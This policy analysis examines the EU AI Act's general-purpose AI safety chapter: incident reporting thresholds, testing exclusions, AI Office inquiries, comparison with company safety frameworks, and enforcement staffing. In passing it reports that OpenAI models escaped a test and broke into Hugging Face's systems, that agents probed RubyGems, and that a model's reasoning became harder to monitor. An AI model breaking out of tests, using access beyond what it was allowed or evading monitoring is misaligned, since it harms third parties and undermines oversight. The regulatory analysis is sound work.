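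In early September, the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that companies still decide how, when and what to report. This is only partly true for signatories. The chapter sets the deadlines and contents of their reports, but the company makes the initial decision about whether an incident is serious enough to report.

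### Whether a cyber breach is a serious incident

That decision depends on Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyber breaches, although the chapter sets a separate deadline for reporting them.

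The difference can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms in the Act. For example, a breach that exposed medical records might infringe data protection rules, and the company would then have five days to report it instead of 15. On the broad reading, signatories have agreed to report every serious cyber breach, even if the Act alone would not require it.

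The narrow reading fits the text better. Under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definition of a term prevails over any competing interpretation, and the Act defines "serious incident". Supporters of the broad reading can point to the recitals, which call for a purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk, and can argue that there would be no reason to list cyberattacks separately if ordinary ones did not count. Even if they are right, a signatory that failed to report an ordinary cyberattack would depart from the Code but would not necessarily infringe the Act.

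Lawyers disagree about the Hugging Face case. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A definition based on harm can easily produce that result, because the same failure of control may or may not be reportable depending on the harm it causes. For example, if a model breaks out of a test and enters a company's network, the incident may be reportable if the model damages systems or exposes personal data, but not if it leaves without doing either.

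In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, by contrast, Hennis (2026) of the consultancy Future Prep doubts that the Act required a report. OpenAI's filing does not settle the question, since a company may report as a precaution. According to GovAI, California officials also found that the incident did not meet their state's mandatory reporting threshold, but California's law is different and has its own definitions.

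The RubyGems case is a weaker candidate. If the agents only retrieved public information, it is hard to see which of the Act's harms they caused. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the case could be a "near miss", which the chapter defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

A near miss does not need its own incident report, but the AI Office can still learn of it through an updated Model Report. A company must update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, and the chapter lists near misses involving that model or a similar one as an example of such grounds. The company must give the Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The duty to update could apply even when an unreleased model was responsible, provided that the company has a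 similar model on the market. In practice, the dispute over Article 3(49) is therefore partly about speed, because an incident report is due within days, while an updated Model Report is due within a "reasonable amount of time".

### Whether the duty covers models in testing

The Act may also not cover the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, because both happened during tests and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

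There are good arguments on the other side. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though a company could reply that it never meant to test its model on anyone else's network. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development, and Recital 115 of the Act refers to serious incidents caused by the development or use of a model. Commitment 9 applies to the "entire model lifecycle", which in the chapter includes development before release. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

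None of this is conclusive. Development continues after a model's release, so Article 55 and the recital would still have a purpose if the Act applied only from release. The chapter's reference to the whole lifecycle cannot widen the Act's scope. Much depends on whether the model in each test was already on the EU market. If it was, the exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market would not help its developer.

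The Commission also could not enforce the duty to report until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Anthropic incidents had all happened.

### The AI Office's questions to the companies

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first round of formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, said the Office had asked companies how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen named no recipients,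 and said that some leading providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Press reports then linked the requests to the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the Office acted after it found the documents voluntarily disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

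The Commission most likely sent its detailed questions about the incidents in a later round than the August requests. Virkkunen's October description of the requests mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same general subjects as in August. By contrast, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

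The exact date of this later round is less certain. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the requests about the breaches in October, which may be when the Commission sent them or only when the earlier requests became public.

The same article cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, including Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission uses its full range of powers, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about themselves.

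An investigation might not resolve the dispute over incident reports. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could pursue that theory without deciding whether a cyber breach is a serious incident, but it would still have to show that the Act applies to a model in testing.

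## How strict the chapter is compared with what companies already did

AI companies began publishing safety rules for themselves in September 2023, almost three years before the Commission could enforce any. In these documents, called frontier safety policies, a company explains how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

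METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six companies that had made the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety policy, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Mistral has signed the Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it may be writing its first such policy.

### What the policies had in common

METR identified nine elements that recur in the twelve policies. It counted them in March 2025, while the experts were still drafting the Code, and again in December. All nine have a counterpart in the chapter:

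| Element | Policies in March 2025 | Policies in December 2025 | Counterpart in the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Systemic risk tiers (Measure 4.1) |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | 11 | Commitment 6 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 | Commitment 5 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 | Measure 4.2 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Measure 4.2 |
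| Drawing out full capabilities in tests | 7 | 7 | Appendix 3.2 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 9 | Measure 1.2 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | Commitment 8 |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | 12 | Measure 1.3 |

The chapter's basic procedure was already common: test the model, compare the results with a threshold, then add safeguards or stop. But signatories also have to state conditions for halting development and try to draw out a model's full abilities. A third of the twelve companies had not stated such conditions, and five had not said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities.

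The counts include every policy that contains an element, even if the wording is weak. For example, xAI's policy has thresholds, but it describes them as ones the company "may utilize".

### How the policies scored against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much twelve companies commit to in their policies. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

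Governance had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that combined its peers' best practices would score 75%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the figures were 17% and 39%. One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

This study found less accountability than METR did. All twelve policies in METR's December 2025 count contained some form of it, but in this study the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Both findings can be true, because a policy can describe some oversight without giving anyone independent responsibility for it.

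The scores do not measure compliance with the chapter. The researchers wanted companies to state the maximum risk they would accept, as a probability and severity of harm. A signatory that instead uses capability-based risk tiers and a label such as "moderate" can satisfy the chapter but would lose points in the study.

### What the chapter tightened and what it added

The chapter requires companies to cover more risks than most policies did. In December 2025, only two of the twelve policies, those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed manipulation as a risk. OpenAI's policy listed persuasion as of METR's March edition but no longer did by December. As a signatory, OpenAI must now assess harmful manipulation whether or not its policy includes it.

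The chapter also requires thresholds to be measurable. Microsoft's policy used qualitative thresholds because they offered flexibility, and Stelling and colleagues found that many policies relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the duty to estimate the probability and severity of harm as a major advance, because companies typically checked only whether a model had reached a capability threshold.

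Several duties had little precedent in the policies:

- giving a regulator unredacted documents about each model
- reporting serious incidents within fixed deadlines
- having outsiders test the model by default before release
- separating the executive who monitors risk from those who run research and products.

METR's nine elements do not include the first two, but that list covers only common practices, so an individual company may have gone further. The separation of roles is new mainly to AI companies. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 links this separation to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

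### Whether companies do what they write

Stelling and colleagues compared documents, and they acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company may test its models thoroughly despite having a vague policy, or ignore a detailed policy under pressure to launch. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement.

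OpenAI's account of its practices has changed. When it signed the Code, the company wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that doing so reinforced many measures it had pioneered, and pointed to its 2023 Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law, though the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had "strengthened" its approach in line with the EU framework.

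That last word suggests that the Code, or the prospect of enforcement, changed some of what OpenAI did, though this is still the company's own description of itself. OpenAI had had a written policy for more than two years when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### California's law as a comparison

California's Senate Bill 53 also makes the voluntary policies a legal duty. Its central provision, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, comply with it and publish it on their websites. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

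California's publication requirement is stricter than the Code's. A signatory to the Code gives its full Framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary. Stelling and colleagues also note that California's requirement expressly covers models used inside the company, whereas lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies before a model is on the market.

The chapter is stricter about what the framework contains, since it specifies four risks and requires measurable tiers. The EU's maximum fines are also far higher than California's, which reach $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework.

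### What changed between the third draft and the final text

When the drafters cut the number of commitments after the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they also changed the substance:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside work before release | Independent assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations | Independent model evaluations | Narrower |
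| Risks every company must assess | The four specified risks | The same four | Unchanged |
| Public disclosure | Information relevant to public understanding of the risks, where necessary | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, where necessary | More specific, with the same condition |
| Safety mitigations | State of the art, with further reductions below the acceptable level as appropriate | Appropriate, and enough to make the risk acceptable | Looser |
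| Security | At least level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, or equivalent | A goal set by the company that covers at least a defined non-state attacker and insiders | Looser in form |
| Retaliation against staff who inform the authorities | A separate commitment not to retaliate | An example of a healthy risk culture | Looser |

The change on security is probably smaller than it looks, because both versions are aimed at well-resourced non-state attackers. The change on retaliation matters more for the Code than for staff, who may still be protected by the EU's whistleblower directive.

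Outside testing was the most disputed of these subjects. The first draft already called for independent expert testing before release, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported, although the AI Act does not require outside audits. The think tank interface (March 2025) called the question "fiercely contested" and argued for stringent third-party assessments. The final text kept the duty but limited it to testing the model, leaving the company to decide what the results mean for the risk.

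### What industry asked for

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, lists changes companies wanted, and the final text includes several of them. It is shorter, has no separate adequacy assessment for each model four weeks after notification, and sets no rule on which languages to test in. A PhD is now one of several indicative qualifications for testers. Others may have asked for the same changes, so this paper may not have caused them.

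The paper's larger requests failed. It proposed making outside testing optional, arguing that Recital 114 of the AI Act lets companies choose internal or external tests as appropriate, that qualified evaluators were scarce, and that standards for judging them did not exist yet. It also proposed removing harmful manipulation from the list of required risks, because manipulation depends on the product built around a model and the Act already bans manipulative AI systems separately. Its request on near misses partly succeeded, since companies need not report each one but must still take them into account.

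Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who performs it, so critics are right that outside testing goes beyond the article's wording. But a provider can decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another way. The chapter also exempts companies that search early and find no qualified evaluator, which answers much of the complaint that such evaluators are scarce. The burden on non-signatories is less clear, since the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the Code, including ones the Act does not spell out.

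Industry pushed for a delay as well as changes to the details of the draft. AI Frontiers mentions a letter in which 46 technology executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models.

### Whether it is a real advance

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". AI Frontiers called the Code a massive step in the right direction. The SaferAI study's low scores support both judgements, as does the number of duties that few or no company policies included.

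These opinions are not fully independent of one another. Henry Papadatos, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, also co-wrote the SaferAI study and gave feedback on the Code during drafting. He and CSET both wrote in July 2025, before any company had to apply the final text.

The CSET and AI Frontiers articles sometimes make the chapter sound stricter than it is. A company can amend its Framework at any time if it records the change and the reason, but CSET writes that tiers set in advance prevent a company from adjusting its risk tolerance shortly before a release. Companies must publish summaries of their documents only if publication is necessary. AI Frontiers mentions the requirement without this condition, while CSET includes the condition and criticises it for reducing public scrutiny.

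Even with these corrections, there is a good case that the chapter is stricter on paper than what companies already did. The case is strongest for outside testing, incident reports and internal oversight, where the chapter adds specific duties. It is weaker for the level of acceptable risk, which companies still choose.

### How much it leaves to the companies

GovAI's October 2026 report on biological risk finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate that risk. This makes results hard to compare and leaves the AI Office with little information about how companies escalate and respond to worrying findings. GovAI recommends that companies link each capability threshold to a specific response and use a standard format to report how much a model helps with biological tasks.

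Martino Lena gives two examples from the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI chose to count the refusal as a success, which cautiously assumes that the model could have done the task. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended).

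The chapter does constrain the first choice. It requires testers to have enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a model's score, so a company could not count every refusal as inability. In the second example, a signatory must tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning becomes less legible, but no measure sets a limit on that loss.

A common limit would remove some of this discretion, and other industries have one. AI Frontiers cites the US aviation regulator, which accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The aviation industry can estimate such rates from long experience, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a model that might help build a biological weapon, so a numerical limit for AI could seem more precise than it is. GovAI's proposals are more practical because they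 would make companies' choices comparable without requiring a common numerical limit. Some of the proposals would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

### Catastrophic risks and fundamental rights

Civil society groups had a different complaint about the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the risks companies had to assess did not include discrimination or privacy. It pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 mentions both bias and privacy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy likewise warned that the draft was moving away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights.

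Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* criticised the same list, arguing that it would exclude smaller companies and researchers. It considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four risks, but loss of control has looked less speculative since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's escaped models targeted Hugging Face itself. The chapter also applies only to models with systemic risk and has simpler rules for small companies.

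The final text moved partly towards CDT's position. According to the industry paper, the draft only encouraged companies to consider the secondary lists of risks. Under the final Measure 2.1, signatories must draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy when they compile their lists of possible risks.

The concession may have little effect, however, because biased output is common in much weaker models, so a company could argue that it is not a systemic risk. Other EU laws also cover discrimination and data protection, which is a reasonable argument for focusing this chapter on dangers they do not address. But CDT is right that the Act does not rank those dangers above fundamental rights, so the choice of the four required risks reflects the drafters' priorities as well as the law.

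### Who checks

Much of the chapter relies on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", so how strict it is in practice depends on whether the AI Office has enough people to challenge a company's interpretation of them.

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts backed the target of 160 staff by 2030 in an open letter to the Commission, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders. The site expects a team of 36 to act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

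If 15 providers each released four fully assessed models a year, they would produce 60 Model Reports. A unit of 36 people, each working 220 days a year, would have 7,920 working days, or roughly 132 per report. That is enough time to read every report closely and question the company about it.

Repeating the tests would take much longer. If three testers each spent 20 working days on each of the four specified risks, they would need 240 person-days per model. The whole unit could retest 33 of the 60 models in a year, but only if it did no other work, such as investigating incidents.

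The number of staff matters less for rules with a fixed limit. A small team can see that an incident report took more than five days to arrive, or that a company blocked an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, as long as someone tells it about the incident or findings. Judging whether a safety margin is wide enough, or whether a test reflects the latest research, requires specialists who know the subject as well as the company's own staff do.
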